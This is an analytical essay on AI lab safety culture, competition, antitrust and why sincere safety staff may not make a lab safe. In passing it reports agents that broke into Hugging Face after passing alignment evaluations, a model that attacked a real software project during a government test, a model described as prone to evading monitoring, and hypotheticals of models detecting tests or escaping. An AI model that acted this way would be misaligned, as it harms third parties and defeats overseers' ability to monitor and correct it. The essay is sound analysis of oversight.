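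The antitrust risk depends on what the labs agree to do together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists options that include testing each other's models, sharing accident reports and agreeing to pause at a danger threshold. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said cooperation on safety in general needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. But the same article warns that government guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, a possible model for AI, does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, says that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output. The legal risk is therefore greatest for agreements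 to slow down, which would do the most to end the race.

The government has not clarified the position. It withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to the commentary *The “Safety” Cartel*.

There are good reasons to refuse AI labs an antitrust waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller companies feared it would strengthen the largest labs. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

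Antitrust law can explain why the labs have not signed a private pact to slow down, but it doesn't excuse any one lab's speed, because the law does not stop a lab from slowing down on its own. It also would not stop Congress from limiting every lab's pace.

### When care pays

Companies also make money from being careful. Customers notice a chatbot that invents facts or an agent that deletes the wrong files, and they can switch to a competitor. Trout therefore expects competition to reduce frequent, visible faults. Competition does much less to prevent rare disasters, because buyers can't easily tell which model is less likely to cause one, and most of the victims would not be customers.

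A company that takes hidden risks may also get caught. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which customers sometimes discover that a developer has ignored safety and refuse its product. In the two-lab version, if a lab that ignored safety to move faster lost everything when exposed, a 42% chance of exposure would be enough to keep a lab careful, as long as its rival was careful too. The real chance of exposure depends on how much outsiders can see.

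An accident at one company can damage its whole industry. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators realised that the public would judge them together and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI companies have a similar shared interest in preventing accidents, but each would still prefer the others to bear the cost.

Askell and colleagues asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most likely reason was that regulation, lawsuits and customers make carelessness expensive. AI law is not yet that strong. The maximum fine under California's SB-53 is $1 million, about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

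### What pressure does not explain

Labs under similar pressure behave differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the scores that the Future of Life Institute gave companies in 2025 for preparing to control AI at least as capable as people. Out of 4, Anthropic scored 1.0, Google DeepMind 0.77, OpenAI 0.67, Meta 0.33 and xAI 0.23. Anthropic scored highest even though it was spending its investors' money while Google and Meta had huge advertising profits. A company's leaders and culture, including whom it hires and promotes, must matter too. But no company got more than a D, which suggests a common cause. That could be competition, or it could be that nobody yet knows how to do the work.

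It is also too easy to explain everything a lab does by competition. A rushed release can be attributed to pressure from rivals, and a delayed one to the lab protecting its reputation with customers. Because this account fits both outcomes, it doesn't explain why the lab chose one over the other.

A more useful version of the claim predicts that labs take less care when a rival is close and more when they are well ahead. It would be wrong if, over many releases, a lab's testing time and the share of computing power it gave to safety did not depend on how close its nearest rival was. It would also be less plausible if organisations with no rivals and nothing to sell cut as many corners as the labs do.

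The evidence so far is mixed on whether competition makes labs cut back on safety. OpenAI's tests got shorter between 2023 and 2025 as it faced more competition, which fits the prediction. But it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra when its rivals were close, and the UK AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, let a model attack a real software project. If the labs published how long they tested each model and how much computing power they gave to safety, outsiders could check the prediction against rivals' release dates.

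## Does trust in the safety staff show that the company is safe?

Labs under similar commercial pressure behave differently, so the people inside them must make some difference. Many employees take comfort from this. They know the colleagues who work on safety, they think well of them, and they conclude that the company has the danger in hand. People rarely spell out this argument from trusted colleagues, but it needs roughly five premises:

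1. The safety staff are able and sincere.
2. They work on the risks that matter.
3. They have the time, resources and information they need.
4. What they find can change what the company does.
5. They can solve the problem before the company builds something too dangerous to get wrong.

Someone who has worked beside a safety team for a year can judge well whether its members are capable and sincere, but that experience gives them much less evidence about the other four premises.

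### What insiders can see

Insiders see things that outsiders can't, and they have corrected real errors. In 2022 Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, published "Common misconceptions about OpenAI", which disputed the belief that most of the company's alignment researchers had left for Anthropic. Leaving aside the people who studied models' inner workings, the main alignment team had seven members when Anthropic's founders left at the end of 2020. Four were still at OpenAI when he wrote, and none had gone to Anthropic. Hilton also confirmed critics' claim that most of OpenAI's researchers worked on making models more capable, with roughly 100 on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy.

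One critic accepted the count of seven but thought it misleading, because many people who cared about safety had held other jobs at OpenAI and had left over disagreements with its leaders. He also put the number doing real safety work closer to ten than 30, because he thought some of the projects mainly improved the product. Hilton had settled a narrow question that no outsider could have, but he could not settle whether 30 researchers were enough or what should count as alignment research.

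Calvin French-Owen made a similar correction in July 2025, after just over a year at OpenAI, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). He wrote that safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading OpenAI's critics, and that everyone he had met there was trying to do the right thing. This is good evidence against the view that OpenAI's safety work is only for show. Even Coxon and Robinson, the harshest critics among recent leavers, praised their colleagues or their efforts, so the premise that staff are capable and sincere is well supported.

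### Which risks the staff work on

French-Owen also saw the safety staff work more on practical harms, such as hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation and help with biological weapons, than on what he called theoretical ones, such as an AI that rapidly improves itself or seeks power. Some worked on the theoretical risks, but these were not the focus.

The practical risks on the list matter, since biological weapons could kill a great many people. But French-Owen's account should offer less comfort to someone who fears that humans will lose control of AI, because although he reported plenty of effort, most of it went to other problems.

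The number of safety staff has the same weakness. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He estimated that about 200 people there work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. That is about 7% of OpenAI's headcount the previous summer. Kolter's list included the people who build guardrails and run tests, those who apply the Preparedness Framework, the alignment team, those who write the rules for how models should behave, and investigators. He added that other teams had taken over some of the research of the two safety teams OpenAI dissolved in 2024.

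A company could have 190 of those people on guardrails and ten on alignment, or the reverse, and the total would be the same.

### Time, resources and information

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of able and sincere people without enough resources. Its members did not get the computing power they expected.

Lack of information may be a harder problem, because money doesn't reliably fix it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project testified under subpoena to the New York City Council in October 2026 that developers' ability to notice misalignment was already "quite poor" and would get much worse (Gioino, 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). He said the field was more like psychology than engineering, because developers train their systems rather than design them piece by piece. His example was the group of agents that broke into Hugging Face. They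 had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", but OpenAI still took days to find out what they had done.

Kokotajlo has long campaigned for a slowdown, but the example doesn't depend on his opinions. If a model passes its tests and then attacks another company, even a conscientious tester would have passed it. Coxon told the same hearing that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. If so, the staff know less than they used to about the systems they are meant to protect.

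Information also has to reach the people who make decisions. Courthouse News reports that Tasha McCauley, a former OpenAI director, testified at the Musk trial that the board had lacked "a high degree of confidence that we were informed". She was describing an earlier board, and OpenAI has since changed its arrangements. But on her account, the safety staff could have done excellent work then without the directors learning what they needed to know.

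### Whether findings change decisions

Kolter's committee has four members and the authority to halt a release, according to Fortune (2025). He testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. This is evidence that safety findings can affect a launch, but its strength is hard to judge without knowing how often the committee had reason to object. Two requests could mean that the committee was vigilant or that it let a lot through.

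OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the autumn of 2026 after poor alignment results, so in that case the findings changed a decision. But it had released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, and Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked why in a letter, given that OpenAI had acknowledged that the model would be harder to monitor and more prone to evade monitoring. If the letter describes that acknowledgement accurately, the staff found a problem and the company went ahead anyway. The release may still have been reasonable if heavier monitoring made up for the problem, but we can't tell from the staff's sincerity whether that judgement was made well.

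Alex Turner's experience at Google DeepMind suggests that an organisation can ignore a warning without anyone rejecting it. Turner, a researcher who left in June 2026, told the council that he had tried to stop or change a contract with the Pentagon. He sent Demis Hassabis 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who Turner said "never finished evaluating" them before Google signed. This is only Turner's account, and it concerns a military contract, not a test of a model. But everyone involved may have acted in good faith. Turner may have been right, Hassabis may have wanted a proper review, and the executives may have meant to finish it.

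Findings can't change anything if people are afraid to report them. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. Balesni said the company had punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. An outsider can't easily tell who is right. The three also wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI is right about why it fired them, because remaining staff may not know the details either.

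### Whether they can solve the problem in time

Evan Hubinger's reply to Coxon is the best statement of the difference between sincerity and adequacy. In the post, which Stanciuc reproduces, Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but that the company had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

Samuel Marks, a colleague who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, agreed with him. Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He also said that more senior employees tended to be more worried (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

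People who find Hubinger's presence reassuring because he is able and honest have the same reasons to believe him when he says the work is not on track.

The argument is stronger for the models already in use. Hubinger later clarified that he considered today's models low risk, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had made a longer case for a similar view a year earlier, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They judged the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with two reviews, one by Hubinger and another employee and one by METR. A reader can follow the reasoning and see whether outside reviewers found flaws in it, which is much better than taking a stranger's word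 that the team is good. But the report covers the models of summer 2025, and Anthropic has released much more capable ones since.

OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that more capable AI will work out how to make its successors safe. Nolan reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has recently made this case while also calling for a slower pace. The hope may be justified, but people would have to rely on an AI's alignment research before they know how to tell whether that AI is aligned.

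A company can be safe without solving the problem itself if it doesn't build the dangerous system until someone has solved it. The staff would then need only enough knowledge to recognise that they don't know enough, and enough influence to make the company wait. Hubinger's admission would be much less alarming if it came from a company that had stopped. The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the staff have this influence, and the company might have to wait for years while its rivals kept selling.

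### How the doubts add up

Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of the five premises, and that the premises are independent of one another. The chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. Each premise seemed likely, but the conclusion is more likely false than true. To be 80% confident in the conclusion, this person would need to be nearly 96% confident in every premise.

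Suppose they then get to know the safety team and become certain that its members are able and sincere. The chance rises only to 41% (0.8⁴). More evidence about the staff's character can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about other things.

The premises are not really independent, though. A well-run company is likely to choose the right problems, fund them properly and listen to the results, so the premises will tend to be true or false together. If they always were, the chance that all of them are true would be 80%, not 33%. You can also make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. A passenger who listed five things that must go right for an airline to be safe, and assigned 80% to each, could conclude that the airline is probably unsafe. The airline's long record of safe flights is much better evidence than those guesses. Nobody has a comparable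 record for systems smarter than people, so we largely have to judge the steps.

### How much praise should change an outsider's mind

An outsider usually doesn't know the safety staff and hears about them from someone who does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can help show how much this secondhand account should matter. The numbers here are only illustrative.

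Suppose the outsider starts with a 30% chance that a lab's safety effort is adequate, and then an employee praises the safety team. At an adequate lab the employee would almost certainly do so, say with probability 0.95. But people tend to speak well of colleagues they like, so an employee of an inadequate lab would probably do it too, say with probability 0.80. The chance that the lab is adequate and the employee praises the team is 0.30 × 0.95, or 0.285. The chance that the lab is inadequate and the employee praises the team anyway is 0.70 × 0.80, or 0.56. The revised probability is

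0.285 ÷ (0.285 + 0.56) ≈ 34%.

The praise has moved the outsider by four percentage points. Other kinds of evidence can move them further:

| What the outsider learns | Probability if the effort is adequate | Probability if it is not | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee praises the safety team | 0.95 | 0.80 | 34% |
| An employee, when asked, does not praise it | 0.05 | 0.20 | 10% |
| The company takes a costly action for safety | 0.50 | 0.10 | 68% |
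| The same action, if well-meaning but inadequate companies often take it too | 0.50 | 0.30 | 42% |

Employees praise their colleagues so often that the praise is weak evidence that a company is safe. When someone hesitates to give it, that is quite strong evidence of a problem, because hesitation is rare.

Praise from additional employees is weaker evidence when their opinions aren't independent. If ten employees formed their opinions independently, their combined praise would raise the 30% to about 70%. But ten friends who eat lunch together and read the same internal messages haven't formed their opinions independently. If they all praise the team because they like its members, the tenth person's praise adds almost no evidence beyond the first's.

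A costly action, such as delaying a profitable release, can greatly raise an outsider's confidence that the company is safe. It shows that someone at the company cares about safety, but a company can care a great deal and still fall short. Anthropic delayed training its next model while its head of alignment science thought the company was not clearly on track. If companies often care but fall short, the table's figure of 0.10 for inadequate companies is too low and the jump to 68% is too large.

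The same caution applies to critics. According to Mills, Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. That is good evidence that he is sincere but much weaker evidence that he is right.

An employee who praises the safety team may have good reason to be more confident that the company is safe than the person listening. They might have seen a test result delay a launch, or a manager hand over computing power without resisting. Either would be much less likely at a bad lab, so seeing it should make the employee much more confident. But if they tell a friend only that the team is excellent, the friend hears the conclusion without the evidence for it.

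### Good people in an organisation that behaves badly

One reader answered French-Owen's essay with an old remark about Google by Johnathan Nightingale, who had run the Firefox browser at Mozilla. "Google as a whole is very different than individual googlers," Nightingale wrote on Twitter in 2019. He said that after Google launched a rival browser, Chrome, in 2008, its staff kept telling Mozilla that they were on the same side, and he thought they "genuinely believed that", according to ZDNet's *Former Mozilla exec*. Meanwhile, Gmail and Google Docs kept developing faults in Firefox, and some Google demonstration sites blocked Firefox as incompatible. Each time Mozilla complained, Google called the problem an accident and promised to fix it within two weeks. Nightingale remembered dozens of these accidents, perhaps hundreds, and said Firefox lost some users each time.

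Nightingale was a former competitor telling his side of the story, and Google maintained that the faults were accidental. Nightingale did not blame Google for Firefox's decline, and Computerworld points out that Chrome took far more users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer than from Firefox.

He thought Google was too competent to have that many accidents, but the same thing could happen without a plan. Suppose Google's engineers use Chrome all day. They notice a fault in Chrome within minutes but hear about a fault in Firefox a week later, from a rival. They sensibly fix the faults that affect the most users first. Google's products then work worse and worse in Firefox, even though every engineer is acting in good faith.

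Concluding that a company is safe because its safety staff are careful risks the fallacy of composition, which is assuming that a whole must have the qualities of its parts. The assumption sometimes holds, since a wall made entirely of red bricks is red, but a wall made of light bricks can still be heavy. Safety is more like weight than colour in this respect, because it depends heavily on how people's work fits together: who checks whose results, who hears about an odd message from an agent, and what happens when a bad test result arrives the day before a launch. Ten careful teams can leave a gap if each assumes that another team is watching it.

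Nightingale's story also suggests a way to study an organisation without judging anyone's motives. Honest mistakes that have nothing to do with incentives should help the company about as often as they hurt it. If most of them help, the company's incentives are probably affecting what people notice and what they fix first. At an AI lab, one could check whether the lab compresses safety tests that run late or gives up the launch date. OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o to meet the launch date, and two years later it gave up the date for GPT-6.1 Astra. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but outsiders would learn more from a full list of late tests and what the lab did about each than from opinions about its staff.

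### Bad outcomes and bad people

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a bad outcome that the people responsible were careless or insincere. Suppose a lab runs 200 tests of its agents in a year, and each has a 1% chance of letting an agent reach the outside world. The chance of at least one escape is 87%, although any given team will almost certainly have had none. An escape is therefore weak evidence against whoever ran the test, and much better evidence that a 1% risk is too high for a lab that runs so many tests. The lab's managers are responsible for fixing that.

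Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test run by the UK government, but that doesn't show that the testers didn't care about safety.

People can still be to blame. The OpenAI staff who noticed the agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach may have been at fault, but the breach alone doesn't show that they were.

### How outsiders confuse character with risk

Public arguments about AI safety easily turn into arguments about who is trustworthy. The central fight in the trial of Musk's lawsuit was over whether he or Altman could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports that the judge had warned the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". A jury could have found both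 men honest without learning whether either company's models were safe.

The same confusion also occurs in reverse. Hubinger's post was mainly about risk, but the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport took it as evidence of character. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* described Hubinger and Marks as announcing that they were building a weapon they probably couldn't control and that they had "no interest in stopping". Neither had written that. Marks had said that companies kept going because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. That explanation may be a poor excuse, but it doesn't show indifference. Stanciuc read Hubinger's post as an honest man's description of the state of his work.

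Newport does have a reasonable complaint about the companies. He doubts that current kinds of AI agents can become superintelligent, and he thinks the immediate danger comes from agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few restrictions. He thinks the labs could stop developing those and lose almost no revenue. If he is right, the labs could remove that danger by deciding to, without a scientific breakthrough. Hubinger's sincerity doesn't answer this complaint, because he doesn't make that decision alone.

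People who hear praise make the reverse mistake. French-Owen's remark that "Everyone I met is trying to do the right thing" describes the people he met. It may well reassure a listener worried about extinction, although French-Owen said in the same essay that most of the safety work he saw was about something else. A legislator who learns that 200 people at OpenAI work on safety may picture them all trying to keep AI under human control, but Kolter's figure also includes the people who write the rules for how a chatbot should behave.

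## How sincere staff can stay confident in a company that falls short

A company can take risks that nearly all its employees would reject. Vojta Kovarik, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen in a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*.

He imagines a company that can either race ahead, with a 10% chance of destroying the world, or slow down and certainly lose 20% of its market share. Racing brings no other benefit in this example. A company that cares only about money should race, because a 10% chance of losing everything is a smaller average loss than a certain loss of 20%. Its staff, who would die with everyone else, would presumably rather slow down.

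The company might still race without anyone in it planning to. Companies whose hiring and promotion happen to favour profit tend to outlast the rest, so Kovarik expects successful companies to have such habits whether or not anyone designed them. He lists mechanisms only to show that this outcome is possible, and admits he doesn't know which matter most. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied to the essay with his impressions of how much each mechanism operates there.

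### Who joins and who leaves

Suppose an AI company's work carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 500 people who could work there have each estimated the risk. A hundred people give each of five estimates: 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%. The 200 most worried people refuse to join. The 100 who say 10% join but later leave.

| Group | Their estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 people | 2%, 6%, 10%, 14%, 18% | 10% |
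| The 300 who join | 2%, 6%, 10% | 6% |
| The 200 who stay | 2%, 6% | 4% |
| The 300 who end up outside | 10%, 14%, 18% | 14% |

Nobody has lied or changed their mind, yet the remaining staff put the risk at less than half its true level. They also agree with one another more than the original 500 did. An employee who says 6% no longer works with anyone who says 10%, and may take the lack of disagreement as a sign that 6% is about right.

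In practice, some worried people do join, but even mild selection shifts the average. If half of the least worried group joined, then 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of each more worried group in turn, the average among staff would be about 7%.

Gao called selective hiring "very real". He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to work at OpenAI, and that those who care a lot often become very stressed and leave. Kovarik had suggested that a company might come to prefer recruits who think the risk is low or who are too shy to speak up. But even a company that treated every applicant alike could end up with a calm workforce, because worried people stay away.

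Gao estimated that the vast majority of people at OpenAI did not take the risk of extinction from AI seriously. Another reader of the thread called this "insane", since the heads of the labs say in public that AI could kill everyone. Gao thought it was normal because for most people a job is just a job, and he doubted that the average Amazon employee has strong opinions about delivery drones. OpenAI had also roughly doubled in size every year he had been there, and recruits from Google and Amazon had brought habits from their old employers.

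A third reader objected that this was not normal for OpenAI, which once had many people with strong views about safety. If those people leave and others like them stop applying, the company has filtered them out, whether or not it meant to. Gao's account and this objection can both be true, because rapid growth and the departure of worried staff both lower the average level of worry.

If Gao is right, many calm employees have never estimated the risk, so their calm is not evidence that the risk is low.

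### A different kind of selection at Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't fit this account so well, because it attracts people who are already worried. Hubinger, for example, believes AI could kill everyone and still works there. Until Coxon left, the company had mostly avoided the angry public resignations that OpenAI suffered, as Fortune (2026) noted. But Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) describes a run of warnings and departures that February, including an Anthropic researcher who left partly to write poetry.

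Selection can still make the staff of such a company overconfident, because people also differ about whether joining it helps. Suppose that Anthropic's presence in the race makes no difference to the risk of catastrophe, but potential recruits disagree about its effect. Equal numbers think it lowers the risk by four percentage points, lowers it by two, makes no difference, raises it by two, or raises it by four. If only those who think Anthropic lowers the risk take a job there, its staff will believe, on average, that it lowers the risk by three points. They can overrate their employer in this way even if they fear AI as much as any critic does.

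Bidders at an auction face the same problem. If nobody knows what an oil field is worth, the company that overestimates it most usually wins.

Another reader of Kovarik's essay thought nothing on his list was more important than staff's belief that a less careful company would otherwise take their lab's place. Staff who believe this approve of a risky plan, so nobody has to get them to act against their better judgement.

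### Why worried staff may go along

Some employees will think a plan is too dangerous and stay anyway. Suppose a launch needs at least 15 of a team's 20 engineers. All 20 want to stop it, and each would give up their job if that would stop it, but not otherwise. An engineer who refuses alone loses the job, and the launch goes ahead with the other 19. It takes six refusals to stop it. If each engineer expects the others to comply, all 20 will carry out a launch that none of them wants. Each will also see 19 colleagues working normally and may conclude that nobody else is worried.

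Kovarik advises people not to comply with things they oppose, even though the company can replace them. That makes refusal look even more pointless, but replacing people causes delays, and the replacements are probably less skilled, or the company would have hired them already.

Employees can partly solve this problem by speaking together. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people at the leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary. Willison gives a later count of 1,324 signatories. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Gao, who signed it, added that the world was in "a deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive it.

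The statement was a fairly safe way to dissent, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and Amodei signed it. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Some may have feared their employers, while others may only have wanted to avoid abuse online. The signatories did not promise to refuse any work, so an engineer on the team of 20 who saw six colleagues' names on such a list would know they were worried but not whether they would help stop the launch.

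Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a first-day count showing that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic had signed the statement, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The percentages use staff numbers from LinkedIn. The gap is consistent with worried people preferring to work at Anthropic, but news of the statement may also have spread faster there.

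Kovarik assumed that a company would fire or sideline people who object. Gao wrote that OpenAI rarely fired anyone for caring about extinction. The only person arguably fired for acting on that worry was Leopold Aschenbrenner, and his case was complicated. Most worried people who left did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Another reader asked whether firings were rare only because staff were afraid to act. Gao doubted it because he thought others had done as much as Aschenbrenner and kept their jobs.

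OpenAI has since fired three safety researchers, for reasons the two sides dispute. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had signed the July statement, but so had about 350 colleagues, so her signature alone is unlikely to be why she was fired. The firings still weaken Gao's reassurance.

High pay can also keep people in jobs they have doubts about, as Kovarik points out. Gao thought money mattered less than outsiders suppose, especially among senior staff. In his experience, they want to achieve something great in machine learning, enjoy writing code, or like taking part in something important. He guessed that very able people who mainly want money leave after a few years to retire or start a company. If so, the people who stay after becoming rich are those who most enjoy the work, and they would find it hard to stop.

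### What one team knows and another doesn't

The facts that reveal a danger may be scattered across a company. Suppose the testing team knows that a new model can often detect when it is being tested. The security team knows of a weak point in the research network, and a third team plans to let the model run experiments overnight with nobody watching. None of these facts is very alarming alone, so each team can truthfully report that it sees no emergency. But anyone who knew all three would want to stop the overnight runs.

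In Kovarik's version, a company could exploit this by keeping the teams apart. It could even have a team that understands the whole risk, as long as that team stayed isolated and its members left before they made many friends. He adds that nobody would have to arrange this, because a team that never gets enough money tends to break up on its own.

Gao thought deliberate secrecy between teams explained little, "at least not yet". OpenAI had not often kept projects secret internally, and he doubted that the secrecy it did have determined whether many people worried about extinction. But he did see that even without deliberate secrecy, teams stop talking as a company grows unless someone works to keep them in contact, which is partly why large companies have several teams doing the same job. Even when teams do talk, changing what they do often takes a lot of work from senior managers.

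Gao was discussing general worry about extinction, and the main arguments about that are public, so an engineer can read them even if other teams keep secrets. But no public essay would tell that engineer about a weak point in the company's own network. Splitting information between teams could therefore greatly affect whether staff prevent a particular accident, even if it has little effect on what they believe about AI in general.

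The breach of Hugging Face may be an example. One OpenAI team saw the agents' message board in late May, and the agents were still running in July. Perhaps the people who could have stopped the agents never heard about it. Or perhaps they heard and were not alarmed, in which case more meetings would not have helped.

### Which safety work gets support

Promotion and funding seem to have a stronger effect. Gao wrote that people at OpenAI gain promotions and resources by doing things that are obviously useful to the company. He did not blame the company much, since a company that ignored usefulness would waste its money and fail. But as a result, alignment research gets "a huge boost" if it also makes models more capable or prevents an embarrassing failure in a product that millions of people use. He thought this probably explained why so many projects used the language of alignment but were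 really about GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, rather than the much more powerful systems that the original problem concerned.

A sensible manager could produce this result without caring any less about safety. Suppose the manager can fund only one of two proposals. One would stop agents from deleting customers' files, and its author expects progress within a month. The other would study whether a model could hide its aims from testers less capable than itself, and it might take three years and fail. The manager will often choose the first. After several years of such choices, most senior safety staff will be people whose work helped the product, and they can truthfully tell outsiders that the company has always supported them.

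A lab can also give its safety staff computing power more easily than it can delay a launch for them. If a safety team uses 5% of the chips, everyone else works slightly more slowly, but a month's delay makes the whole company wait. An employee might see managers grant ten requests for chips and people and still not know how they would respond to a request for delay.

Some evidence suggests that worried people can rise at a lab. Samuel Marks said that staff at Anthropic tended to be more worried the more senior they were, whereas one would expect the opposite if the company promoted people for being calm. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to take more care over safety, so its senior staff may differ from those at other labs.

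Gao also noticed some hostility to safety work, which he traced to a wider dislike of excessive caution in society. He admitted some sympathy with that dislike, and said many alignment researchers share it.

### Two pictures of a lab

People who accept all these mechanisms can still disagree about what kind of organisation results. Some critics on LessWrong believe that a lab's concern for safety is real but shallow. In their view, the staff mean well, and the leaders may too. The lab funds safety research and keeps its promises as long as doing so requires little sacrifice. Whenever safety seriously conflicts with the lab's power or its progress towards more capable AI, the lab chooses those over safety. It then changes its account of itself to explain why this was the responsible choice, and employees who can't accept the new explanation leave.

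Drake Thomas, a member of Anthropic's pretraining team, gave a milder account in a discussion of Mikhail Samin's essay. He thinks it "extremely implausible" that Anthropic's leaders are working together to deceive the staff while pursuing profit, partly because so many of the staff had quit OpenAI in protest at that sort of behaviour. He finds it much more plausible that the leaders mean well and sometimes do harm anyway. They may have biased beliefs, or describe events in self-serving ways that don't feel to them like lying. Employees who care less about the mission may work without enough oversight. Decision-makers may fail to consider a consequence, or may be bad at part of the job. In a large organisation, some tasks also get dropped without any one person being at fault.

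Thomas's argument about former OpenAI staff counts against a conspiracy, but the critics' explanation doesn't require one. In their view, the leaders may sincerely believe what the lab says about itself, so suspicious employees would have no secret to discover.

The two pictures lead to different predictions:

| Event | If power always wins | If well-meaning people make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| A safety promise is about to become expensive | The lab drops it or reinterprets it | The lab keeps it in some cases |
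| Staff find a serious fault before a profitable launch | The lab launches and explains why this is responsible | The lab delays once its leaders understand the fault |
| Someone points out a mistake that is costly to fix | The lab finds a reason not to fix it | The lab usually fixes it |
| Staff make small mistakes | Most of them help the company | Many of them help nobody |

The labs' record on their promises fits the harsher view quite well, especially OpenAI's pledge of computing power and the danger threshold that Anthropic removed just as it was starting to apply.

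Launches and repairs fit Thomas's account better. Anthropic held Mythos back, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and accepted much heavier monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. A false tip to the Philadelphia police did not benefit Anthropic. A critic could still say that each sacrifice improved the lab's reputation or was too small to threaten its position. But after 2026 it is hard to maintain that safety loses in every serious conflict, unless a conflict counts as serious only when safety loses.

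Thomas's account also allows for much of what the critics see. Even if everyone at a company were honest, biased beliefs and self-serving descriptions would push its mistakes in its own favour. The record so far looks most like this pattern. Labs have given things up when a test or an accident revealed a specific fault, but they have been much readier to find reasons to loosen a general promise.

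An employee who accepts Thomas's account still has much to find out. Thomas asks which people will run a project competently and pay attention to safety, what biases persist in each part of the company, and whether the failures are bad enough that working there does more harm than good. He would like outside critics to help answer these questions.

### Problems with explaining beliefs this way

An explanation based on selection can fit almost any behaviour. Its defenders can say that worried staff who leave have been selected out, that those who stay and say nothing are afraid, and that those who stay and speak freely, as Gao does, are kept to make the company look good. Kovarik recognised this danger, writing that when a study finds no sign of a mechanism, someone can always say that the real one is "even more indirect". He compared the problem to research on discrimination, where an employer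 may discriminate without a written policy, but a determined critic can also suspect discrimination that isn't there.

Researchers who study discrimination send employers pairs of job applications that are identical except for the applicant's name, and count the replies. Someone could send labs similar pairs in which only one applicant mentions a fear of extinction from AI. This would show whether recruiters turn worried people away, but not how many worried people never apply, and by Gao's account that is a large part of the selection at OpenAI.

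Selection also affects the critics. In the example with 500 people, the 300 outside the company estimate the risk at 14% on average, four points too high. If the most worried of them are also the most likely to campaign or write essays, the public will mostly hear estimates of 18%. People who work for campaign groups have their own reasons not to change their minds, because their jobs make little sense if the danger is small.

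Sorting also doesn't show which side is wrong. If the true risk in the example were 4%, the people who stayed would be right on average, and everyone else would have been too worried. Sorting is a reason to give less weight to agreement within either group, but not to believe the other group.

### What would settle it

A lab could test for selection by asking its staff the same few questions every year, starting on their first day. How likely is a catastrophe? Is this company making it less likely? Would you report a serious problem, and do you think anyone would act on it? The survey would have to link each person's answers over time without revealing who they are. If the average estimate fell from 6% to 4% because the people who said 10% had left, that would be selection. If the same people lowered their own estimates, they might have learned something reassuring, or they might have persuaded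 themselves without good evidence. The lab could also compare how often the most and least worried staff leave or win promotion, and ask people who decline its job offers why.

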